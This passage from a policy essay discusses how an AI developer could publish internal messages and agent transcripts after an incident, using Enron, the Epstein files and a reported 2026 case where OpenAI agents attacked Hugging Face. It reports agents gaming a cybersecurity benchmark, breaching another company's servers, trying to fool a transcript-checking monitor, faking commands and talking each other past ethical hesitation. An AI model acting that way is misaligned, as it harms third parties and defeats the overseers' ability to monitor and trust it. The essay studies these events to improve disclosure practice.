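Language models also help the people doing the redaction. A model can recognise that "I start chemo on Monday" is medical information without a list of search terms, and can process 500,000 messages without the fatigue a human reviewer would feel. The company can also have an agent try to identify its employees from the redacted messages before it releases them. But the company has to protect them with the tools available on the day of the release, and anyone who keeps a copy can try to identify them later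 with a better model.

### People who never worked at the company

Most of the personal data that BeyondRecognition found in the Enron email belonged to employees, but some belonged to their spouses and children and to outside contractors. These family members and contractors had no say in how Enron used its email, and they were unlikely to see FERC's request for comments.

An AI developer's records could expose far more outsiders because they can include users' conversations. An engineer looking into a complaint might paste a user's conversation into a workplace chat, and a safety team might share examples of users who seemed suicidal. Transcripts of AI agents' work can also include the contents of files the agents opened. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, for example, may contain information about people who have never used an OpenAI product.

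Removing users' names would not reliably protect them. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, published interviews that an AI had conducted with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after redacting some details. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 of the transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. From the descriptions of that research, the agent named 11 of the scientists. The researchers judged nine of these identifications correct, though they could not be completely sure.

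Those scientists at least knew they were giving an interview. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce doesn't expect a regulator to publish the conversation, and probably won't find out in time to object. The safest rule is to leave users' conversations out of a public release and describe in a sentence or two what each one showed. If the exact words matter, the company can ask the user for permission or let an investigator read them in private.

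### A better order of steps

After narrowing the collection to relevant material, the publisher should write down what counts as personal data and when to keep it in anyway. For example, a manager's illness is normally private, but it may explain why nobody answered a warning for three weeks. Without written rules, reviewers will decide such cases inconsistently.

Reviewers next need to group the copies of each message, including those quoted in replies, so that every copy gets the same redactions. The US Department of Justice seems to have failed to do this in January 2026, when it released files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) reports that one document appeared six times with different information blacked out each time. A reader can fill in such gaps by comparing the copies. Reviewers also need to open every attachment, including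 files embedded in other files, and withhold anything their software cannot read.

The people in the messages should then get a chance to check them. FERC eventually had a decent procedure for this, which let those who had submitted documents log in to see what it planned to re-release, with at least three weeks' notice. But it did this only after the original release, and only for the submitters. An AI developer could give each current and former employee a private preview of the messages that they wrote or that mention them. They will spot things that software would miss, such as a nickname or a joke about someone's pregnancy.

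Even after all these steps, a release can still expose personal data. The Epstein release contained 3.5 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, according to KTVU's *Epstein files latest* (2026). The Department of Justice had 500 people review the files beforehand. It still had to withdraw several thousand documents and media files after lawyers complained that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims, as PBS's *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026) reports. The exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs.

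The publisher needs to test the redaction. One way is to plant invented sensitive messages in the collection before searching it for personal data. If the search finds 990 out of 1,000 planted messages, it probably finds about 99% of real messages of that kind. The planted messages should include difficult ones, such as a scanned form or a remark about someone's health that uses no medical terms, or the test will overstate how well the search works.

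Another test is to read a random sample of what is left. If *k* sensitive messages remain among *N*, and reviewers read *n* of them at random, the chance that they find none is approximately:

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

In the earlier example, a search with 99% recall leaves 100 sensitive messages among about 490,000. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 80% of the time. If reviewers read 1,000 messages and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1,500 sensitive messages remain. To be equally confident that fewer than 100 remain, they would have to read about 14,500 and find nothing. These figures assume that reviewers recognize every sensitive message they read, so at least two people should check each message in the sample.

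A separate team with different software should also search the collection, since this is how most of the leftover Enron data was found. Somebody should try to identify the people behind the codes, using an AI agent and the public web. If any of these tests reveals a type of mistake the original search missed, the publisher should fix the search and run it again on everything, because correcting only the examples in the sample leaves the same mistake in the rest of the collection.

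The publisher can then release a small batch and wait for complaints before releasing more. It needs someone on duty to handle those complaints. After redaction mistakes in the Epstein files, the Department of Justice began taking documents down as soon as a victim raised a concern, and aimed to repost a redacted version within 24 to 36 hours, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Justice Department Says It's Taken Down Epstein Files* (2026). Taking documents down quickly limits how many people see a mistake, but the publisher can't retrieve copies that people have already saved.

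The last check has to be on the exact files to be published. In March 2025 the US government released 60,000 pages of records about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, exposing social security numbers and other private information of more than 400 former congressional staff and other officials. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, told Congress that many of these records had already been public with such details blacked out, and that the new release had removed the redactions. The team behind the Hugging Face version of the Enron email rescanned all 171 finished mailbox files before publishing them. They also overwrote the empty space inside the files, where deleted messages can survive.

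## Separating safety decisions from trade secrets and dangerous technical detail

A company may have good reasons to withhold a message that contains no personal data, but for Enron these reasons were fairly weak. By the time FERC published the emails, Enron was bankrupt and its trading schemes were over. California's power exchange, where Timothy Belden had made his impossible offer in 1999, had closed. Someone who learned exactly how Enron's traders had created false congestion could do little with the information.

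An AI developer would probably still be competing with other companies when its emails were published, and its methods would still work. Its staff might also discuss safety and sensitive technical details in the same message. For example, an engineer might write that the new model isn't ready to launch, that the trouble started after a particular change in training, and that a certain phrasing gets past the safeguards. The public has a good claim to know about the warning, but the change in training could be valuable to a competitor, and the phrasing could help someone misuse the model.

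### Why trade secrets and dangerous details need different rules

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as the mix of data it trains a model on. Dangerous technical detail is information that would help a reader cause harm, such as a working method of breaking into a computer system. Companies often call both "sensitive", but they need different tests.

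A publisher can weigh the harm to the company from revealing a trade secret against the public's interest, as FERC claimed to do. If a developer's training had rewarded its agents for breaking rules, the public might need to know that even if competitors learned something too. The company can also decide to publish its own secret, since it would bear most of the loss.

This kind of weighing doesn't work for hazardous detail, because strong public interest in an attack doesn't make it harder to copy. Most of the people at risk are strangers who use the same software, and the developer can't consent on their behalf. The publisher should remove the detail and convey the important facts another way, which is usually possible. For example, to judge whether staff should have stopped a test, readers may need to know that an agent had broken into another company's server, but not how it did so.

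The harm from disclosure also fades faster for some kinds of information than others. A training method loses value as competitors catch up, which in AI may take only a year or two. A software flaw becomes mostly harmless once people have installed a fix, but instructions for making a dangerous pathogen could remain harmful for decades. When information is both commercially valuable and hazardous, the stricter rule should apply.

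### What to do with each kind of record

| Kind of record | Who could be harmed | Does the harm fade? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff messages about launches and safety | The company, and any customers or partners it discusses | Usually within months for plans and deals | Release, without technical details |
| Evaluation results | The company; the public, if the results include dangerous answers or point to an open weakness | Yes for a weakness, once fixed; perhaps never for dangerous answers | Release scores and dates, but not test questions or dangerous answers |
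| Code, architecture and training details | The company and its suppliers; the public, if the details help someone build a dangerous model | Usually within a few years | Summarise |
| Security findings | Anyone who uses the same software | Yes, once users install a fix | Withhold until then |
| Agent transcripts | The company, the public, and anyone whose files or passwords the agents read | Quickly for passwords, slowly for methods of attack | Release redacted excerpts, with figures on how typical they are |

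Staff messages about safety decisions are the main reason to publish anything. In its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the leaders who dealt with a security alert on 5 July had not known about the agents' message board. Staff messages could show why the leaders hadn't heard about it from the team that noticed it in May, and readers could follow them without knowing how the board worked. The risk that publication might embarrass OpenAI or help people sue it is not a good reason for secrecy. A company has a better case for withholding an unannounced product or the terms of a deal.

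Evaluation scores are usually safe to publish too. OpenAI disclosed that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test the agents were taking. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The figures help explain why the agents kept looking for ways to cheat, and publishing them would not help an attacker.

Publishing test questions can inflate later scores, because models may have already seen them. *ClawProBench* (2026), which presents a test for AI agents, recommends delaying the release of new test scenarios and retiring any that leak. A model's answers can also be dangerous. If a model explained how to make a weapon, the developer should report that it answered but withhold the answer.

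People can usually understand a safety decision without seeing code. Training details matter more, because training may have helped cause the incident. OpenAI reported that a certain kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. It published a chart of the trend but revealed little about its methods. A summary like this is often enough, and it also protects other companies with a stake in the code, as UBS had in Enron's trading software.

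But a summary can leave out something important. OpenAI wrote that the incident was driven mainly by agents that used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI removed some of the figures for that effort to protect its intellectual property. It also removed part of the name of a leading agent that had an unusually large budget and appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]". The exact budget might help a competitor, but it would also help anyone trying to work out whether a lower limit could have prevented the attack.

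Security findings help both attackers and defenders, so the timing of their release matters. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software that hosted the message board, about a flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI described the flaw publicly in its technical report on 26 August, giving JFrog seven weeks to deal with it. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack on its systems ended. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it did so "because the technique matters more than the incident".

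Hugging Face could repair its own servers, but companies that run their own copies of a supplier's software have to install the fix themselves, and some will do it late. Before releasing the details, the publisher should ask how many users have installed the fix. Weaknesses in AI models need even more caution. A phrasing that gets past one developer's safeguards might also work on another's model, so fixing the first model doesn't make the phrasing safe to publish.

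### Why agent transcripts are harder to publish

An agent transcript contains the agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the results and, if the developer kept it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting. That reasoning may not be a complete or honest account of why the agent did something, but Enron's investigators had nothing comparable for its traders. The closest equivalent to a transcript was the recordings of the traders' phone calls, which captured only what they chose to tell one another.

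Researchers have published agent transcripts before. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine standard tests and shared all the logs. They used AI to help them read the logs from four of the tests and found behaviour that the scores did not show. Some agents had looked up the test on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. The logs also revealed a fault that had invalidated some of the researchers' own results. But none of the nine tests was about cybersecurity, so these logs were much safer to share than a record of agents breaking into a real company.

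One danger is that agents copy passwords into their own messages. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one software developer's work with AI agents. Of the 45 sessions, 16 contained what looked like passwords or access keys, across 1,326 records. The human had typed only 44 of these records, and the rest were the agents' messages and the commands they gave to their tools. A condensed log of the same sessions contained no matches, because a filter had removed secrets before the log was saved. The filter therefore caught everything the search could recognise, but both might have missed a password in an unusual format. A developer should replace every exposed password before publishing anything, so that any the filter missed no longer work.

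Methods of attack are harder to remove. A transcript of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions, and the failed attempts show an attacker which methods to skip. Removing the commands may not be enough, because the agent's reasoning may describe them in words.

Future agents could also study published transcripts to find out how developers catch them. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had read the ExploitGym paper online and concluded that a scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. They then spent a great deal of effort trying to fool the program, though OpenAI was not running that check.

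Publishing a model's reasoning also carries a commercial risk, because a competitor could train its own model to imitate that reasoning. This is probably one reason OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote.

Readers would also need to know that the transcripts are not fully reliable. METR estimated that agents had faked some of the commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the fakes it found were small experiments. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions Hugging Face's own log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, which investigators could compare with the developer's transcripts.

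### The call to publish the Hugging Face traces

People began asking OpenAI for the transcripts within days of its announcement. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported on 24 July that John Schulman, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder, wanted a detailed transcript. He asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had rationalised its behaviour. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that people could learn from the incident.

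The most prominent request came from Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who said in a post on 25 July that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He wanted OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that he later told *Fortune* he had asked for redacted traces (agent transcripts), so the disagreement was not about publishing live passwords.

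In a television interview on 2 August, Delangue said traces would show what the engineers had asked the agents to do and what steps the agents had taken (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He said this would let people work out whether a human, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake. He also wanted a law requiring companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, added that researchers could use the traces to reconstruct events without relying entirely on the company's account, and might spot moments when staff could have stepped in.

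Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan had already made a similar case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They argued that an agent might cause harm because of how its developer built it, its task and tools, or a misunderstanding. Investigators need activity logs to tell these causes apart, but voluntary incident databases usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning. The paper distinguished between information that belongs in an incident report and information that developers should keep and give to investigators on request, and it did not propose putting everything online. Delangue's reasons justify having someone outside OpenAI read the traces, but not making them public.

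OpenAI first gave details in a talk at a security conference on 5 August. Three weeks later it published a 37-page technical report and a blog post, on the same day as METR's report. None of these contained a complete set of traces. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report did not include code, the prompt researchers had given the agents, or any of the example messages staff had shown at the conference. The report did quote a short note from May in which an agent asked for a missing file, and the blog post included a timeline and more excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning.

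Leaving out the prompt is hard to justify, because half of Delangue's request was for what the engineers had asked the agents to do. METR described the instructions in general terms, saying that they directed each agent to use one particular vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The exact wording would help people judge whether the engineers had made a mistake, and cutting a few technical details would probably make it safe to publish.

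The excerpts are useful but may mislead. OpenAI quoted agents that refused to join the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical", but didn't say how many others refused. More than half of the agents on the message board took part, and METR searched for agents that had thought of warning a human and found no more than six. Readers can tell from these figures that the agents with scruples were not typical.

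Outsiders still can't check whether OpenAI's or METR's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face is closer to the truth, because they don't have the transcripts. OpenAI said that looking up solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents mainly attacked to find out how the scoring program worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since OpenAI also described the agents' efforts to get past the scoring program.

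OpenAI could have published much more without helping attackers. In one of its excerpts, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system and wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and the first agent carried on. This exchange answers much of Schulman's question about how the agents rationalised their behaviour, and it contains no technical detail. OpenAI could release hundreds of passages like it, choosing some at random so readers would not have to trust its selection.

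Delangue wants the law to require companies to publish traces. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires part of this. But Article 55 makes developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to regulators, not to the public.

### Who can check what a company withholds

A company can call almost anything "proprietary" or "dangerous", including an embarrassing admission. Readers of a redacted message can't tell whether the missing text describes a method of attack or a manager's decision to ignore a warning. The company may also be right that it can't explain a redaction without revealing what it removed, so someone outside the company has to read the originals.

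That person can start by rewriting the message without the technical detail and asking whether the company still objects. If it does, it is probably objecting to the fact itself. That objection can be valid, because merely revealing that a particular product has an unfixed flaw can tell attackers where to look. But the company should then be able to say when the danger will pass.

METR did some of this checking in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except the basic terms of the investigation. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether it thought anything important was missing. METR wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is reassuring because METR had seen about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted.

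This safeguard is imperfect. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reviewer appointed by a court or regulator would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

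Different claims also need different reviewers. A judge can read documents in private and decide whether they contain trade secrets, perhaps with help from an expert who doesn't work for a competitor. Judging whether a detail is dangerous requires a security specialist, and the software's supplier will know whether a fix exists. A government cybersecurity agency has the right expertise but may prefer to keep too much secret. Hugging Face could check claims about its own servers, but it was a victim of the attack and campaigns for open models, so it has its own interests.

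The company should give a reason for each redaction, say who would be harmed by removing it, and set a date to reconsider it. The reviewer can then check a random sample. If the company made 2,000 redactions and 15 in a sample of 100 were unjustified, about 300 are probably unjustified. The company should then review all 2,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Monday and Wednesday of that week, its staff exchange seven messages in a chat thread. The launch goes ahead, and a month later someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The table shows how the developer could publish the thread.

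| What the message contains | What the public sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday, a tester reports that the model helped with a forbidden hacking task in 14 of 50 attempts, and gives the wording that worked | Released without the wording | The result shows what staff knew; the wording might work on other models |
| A researcher blames a recent change in training and lists the settings | Summarised as "a researcher suspects a recent change in training" | The likely cause matters, but the settings are a trade secret |
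| A security engineer describes an unfixed flaw in a supplier's software and how to exploit it | Withheld for now, with a note marking the gap | Attackers could use it against the supplier's other customers |
| The tester pastes part of an agent's transcript, with its commands, a password and its reasoning about whether it had permission | Reasoning released, commands summarised, password removed | The reasoning helps explain the agent's behaviour without showing how to copy it |
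| A product manager asks to keep the launch date because a competitor is launching on Friday and a large customer is waiting | Released without the customer's name | Commercial pressure may explain the decision, and the launch is no longer secret |
| The head of safety approves the launch with a new filter and asks for another test | Released in full | This is the decision that people want to understand |
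| On Wednesday, the tester reports that the filter missed 6 of 50 attempts, explains why, and asks for a delay | Released without the explanation | The warning came before the launch; the explanation could help someone get past the filter |

The public can see that the tester gave two warnings, that the head of safety approved the launch after the first, and that nobody in the thread answered the second. To make this clear, the developer has to keep the messages in order, with their dates, and confirm that there were no later replies. It should also check whether someone answered by email or in a meeting, because otherwise the thread could make the head of safety look worse than they deserve.

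The developer can redact the explanation of the weakness from the tester's final message and publish the rest, which shows only that the filter failed six times and that the tester wanted a delay. That doesn't help an attacker much, so the danger doesn't justify withholding the whole message. The developer might call the product manager's message proprietary because it mentions a competitor's launch, but that launch is now public.

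A reviewer should read the whole finished thread, because details that seem harmless separately can reveal something together. If the head of safety had named the filter after the phrase it was meant to catch, that name would reveal the wording removed from the tester's first report.

The developer can fill some of the gaps later. It could describe the supplier's flaw once most customers have installed a fix, and might release the training settings after a couple of years. The wording that got past the safeguards should stay secret as long as it works on any model people still use.

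## Keeping staff willing to write down safety concerns

Readers of that thread could follow the launch decision only because the tester had put both warnings in writing. The tester might have phoned the head of safety instead if they had expected strangers to read the warnings one day. Even perfect redaction would not solve this problem, and a company that wants to keep its messages private will almost certainly raise it.

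The argument is that staff who expect publication write less, which leads the company to make worse decisions about safety, so publishing messages after one incident makes the next more likely. FERC acknowledged a similar problem, that broad disclosure could hinder later investigations, though it was thinking about whether companies would cooperate, not about what their employees would write.

### Whether people write less when they expect readers

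Nobody seems to have measured whether employees elsewhere became more guarded after FERC published Enron's email. Some of the best evidence on whether publication makes people more guarded comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee had long recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Members did not know the Fed kept the transcripts. In October 1993 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that they existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no outside readers with what they said afterwards.

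A 2008 study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to track the topics each member discussed. After the change, newer members came better prepared and used more figures, but they debated less and stayed closer to what everyone else was saying. The three economists looked at whose topics other members took up later and concluded that the better preparation probably outweighed the loss of debate.

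This supports the first premise only in part, because expecting to be read made people more careful as well as more timid. But a central banker has to say something at the meeting, while a nervous engineer can choose not to send the message.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act is a closer comparison because it covers written records. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover interviewed officials for a 2010 book on the act and found little evidence that it had made them record less. The interviews are weak evidence, because officials may not admit to recording less, or even notice it.

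### Companies that teach their staff not to write

Lawsuits have had a clearer effect. Google's workplace chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting, and Google left that choice to employees even when it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing a case about Google's app store, found that the company had intended to subvert the discovery process. He later told the jury it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company.

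Google also ran a training course called "Communicate with Care". In 2024, in a separate case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta noted that the company had taught employees to avoid words that might interest competition lawyers. He wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", but he did not impose sanctions.

Those cases were about competition, but General Motors did something similar with safety. In a 2008 presentation, the company told staff to avoid words such as "defect" when writing about problems with cars, and to write "does not perform to design" instead. The US road safety regulator published the advice in 2014, after GM had taken more than ten years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay, reported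 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

People do write less when they or their employers worry about who might read their messages. But Google and GM feared lawsuits, and that fear would remain even if no regulator ever published another mailbox. An AI developer's staff already know that their messages could end up in court, so a rule allowing publication after a serious incident would add to an existing risk. The extra effect on what they write is probably smaller than the argument implies.

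### What people made of the *Musk v. Altman* messages

Messages revealed in Musk's lawsuit prompted a debate about how executives should write. Musk lost the case, but the two-week trial exposed his threatening texts, Greg Brockman's diary entries about becoming a billionaire, and anxious messages from Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI. Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class* points out that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came off better than most because he wrote so little. It advises executives that a phone call is often safer than an email.

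Nell Minow, who chairs a corporate governance firm, expects anything written down to come out eventually. But she warns that too much caution in writing weakens honest debate inside a company and erodes its memory, so nobody can work out what happened if something goes wrong. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, advises people to write with more discipline rather than write less, recording their intentions, options and reasons "without the snark or speculation".

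Leaving snark out of written messages is sensible, but early safety warnings are often speculation. A tester who notices something odd may have no proof that it matters, and a rule against speculating could persuade them to wait until they have some.

Nobody has yet shown that the trial changed how people at AI companies write. Maura Grossman, who led the comparison of computer-assisted and manual searches of Enron's email, told the magazine that most people know their messages can surface, but that the executives in this case seemed unconcerned. Minow doubted that executives like Musk and Altman would become more restrained.

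### Whether less writing means worse decisions

The second premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly case histories. At GM, engineers and lawyers in different departments each knew part of the ignition problem, and better notes might have helped them combine what they knew. But Valukas also described managers who agreed on a plan in meetings and then did nothing, and notes alone would not have fixed that.

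Fear of managers may deter staff from writing down concerns more than fear of publication does. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, looked at medication errors in eight hospital units. The units with better nurse managers had more recorded errors, the reverse of what she had expected. She attributed this to nurses in those units being less afraid to report mistakes. The study was small, but it suggests that staff decide whether to speak up largely by watching what happens to colleagues who do.

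Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the loss is bigger than any benefit from publication. Managers who expect their emails to be published may take warnings more seriously. Suppose staff at an AI developer write 100 warnings a year and managers act on 60. If the prospect of publication reduces the number of warnings to 85 and managers still act on 60% of them, they deal with only 51. But if managers also become more careful and act on 80%, they deal with 68, eight more than before.

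More generally, let *a* be the share of warnings that managers act on now, *b* the share they would act on if they expected publication, and *d* the fraction of warnings that staff would stop writing. Publication increases the number of warnings that managers act on if:

*b* × (1 − *d*) > *a*

With *a* at 60% and *d* at 15%, *b* has to exceed about 71%. Nobody knows the real figures for any AI developer, and the lost warnings may not be typical. Staff might pass some of them on in person, and might be most reluctant to write down the most serious ones. But anyone who relies on the candour argument needs a reason to think *d* is large and managers would not improve much.

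### The two warnings at OpenAI

The *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI staff had put safety concerns in writing, apparently to no effect. According to Business Standard's reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

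This changes OpenAI's account. In its August technical report, the company acknowledged missing signals in May and June, which could have been a failure to connect scattered information. The emails suggest that executives had also heard a general complaint about monitoring and decided that the schedule mattered more. Twenty House Democrats complained in October that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to Casar (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

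The account rests on messages that the reporters viewed but did not publish in full, and on unnamed employees who were not authorised to speak. Readers cannot see how specific the warnings were, who answered them, or whether anyone followed up in a meeting. The sources may also have chosen which messages to show, as lawyers choose exhibits.

A longer Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes OpenAI's response. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster. The two employees said staff had been raising such concerns for months, and that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years,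 sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had complained internally about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

It is hard to know whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in late October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The company designed those monitors after it knew what had happened, so the test overstates how well they would have worked. Still, the result suggests the two employees were worried about the right thing.

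Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that if anyone sued OpenAI over its agents, the newspaper's headline would be "Exhibit One" and the damages would be high. A cautious company lawyer might draw the unfortunate lesson that staff should raise such concerns by phone. But an employee who gives a warning has a good reason to write it down, because the email proves that they spoke up. Publication is more threatening to the managers who answer warnings. The candour argument treats all staff alike, but the people most likely to stop writing candidly may be those who dismissed the warnings.

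The staff also had little reason to think their messages were private. Outside security researchers told the newspaper they had found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. One, from the company Hacktron, said a flaw the company found in July could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the company said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

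A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each of them:

| Researcher | The researchers' account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. |
| Wang | An executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
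| Balesni | He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. |

They also denied leaking information to *The Information*, which had published an article about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR.

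OpenAI disputed their version. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not describe the violations.

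Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

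Without the evidence, an outsider cannot tell who is right. OpenAI had secrets to protect, and in October it disclosed that someone had planted a recording device in an executive conference room. But whoever is right, OpenAI's failure to explain the dismissals leaves the remaining staff unsure what they are allowed to do. Korbak and others wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is their impression, and nobody has published a survey to test it, but Edmondson's hospital study suggests it is plausible.

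In one way, the OpenAI dispute weakens the argument that publishing emails makes staff less candid, because no regulator had published anybody's mailbox. If OpenAI's staff have become more guarded, the cause is how the company treated three of their colleagues. The dispute also shows that candid conversations can disappear from the record. If the researchers discussed safety in auto-deleting messages, a later investigator will have the same trouble recovering them as the lawyers who wanted Google's chats.

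### What whistleblower law covers

Even if the researchers had been raising safety concerns, the law might not have protected them. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not those who go to the press or private groups. Nolan reports that Bullock had no firm view on whether the firings were right, but thought that sharing information with private groups probably should not have legal protection.

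That limit is reasonable, since without it an employee could hand trade secrets to any organisation that says it works on safety. But OpenAI had invited METR in. When a company asks staff to work with an outside evaluator, it should put in writing what those staff may share. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind.

Staff who go to the government also have gaps in their protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law and that the protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of lawbreaking. An engineer who thinks a test is dangerous may not be able to point to any law it breaks.

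California's SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that are legal, but only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The two OpenAI employees' complaint about monitoring might not have met that test. The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility.

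A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors. Sayidali and colleagues call the whistleblower bill the strongest proposal so far, but see gaps in it.

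Most people raise a concern inside their organisation before they consider contacting a regulator. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist reports that nearly all the whistleblowers he had worked with had first tried an official internal channel. OpenAI published its policy for such reports in October 2024, but its channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. Staff are more likely to trust a channel run by someone outside the legal team.

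### How aviation protects what people say

Airline pilots' conversations in the cockpit are recorded, but US law limits how the recordings can be used. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, may not release them to the public, but it publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. The public can read that a pilot missed a warning without hearing the pilot's last words on television, and a conversation about the pilot's divorce normally stays private. Courts can let lawyers use a recording under strict conditions.

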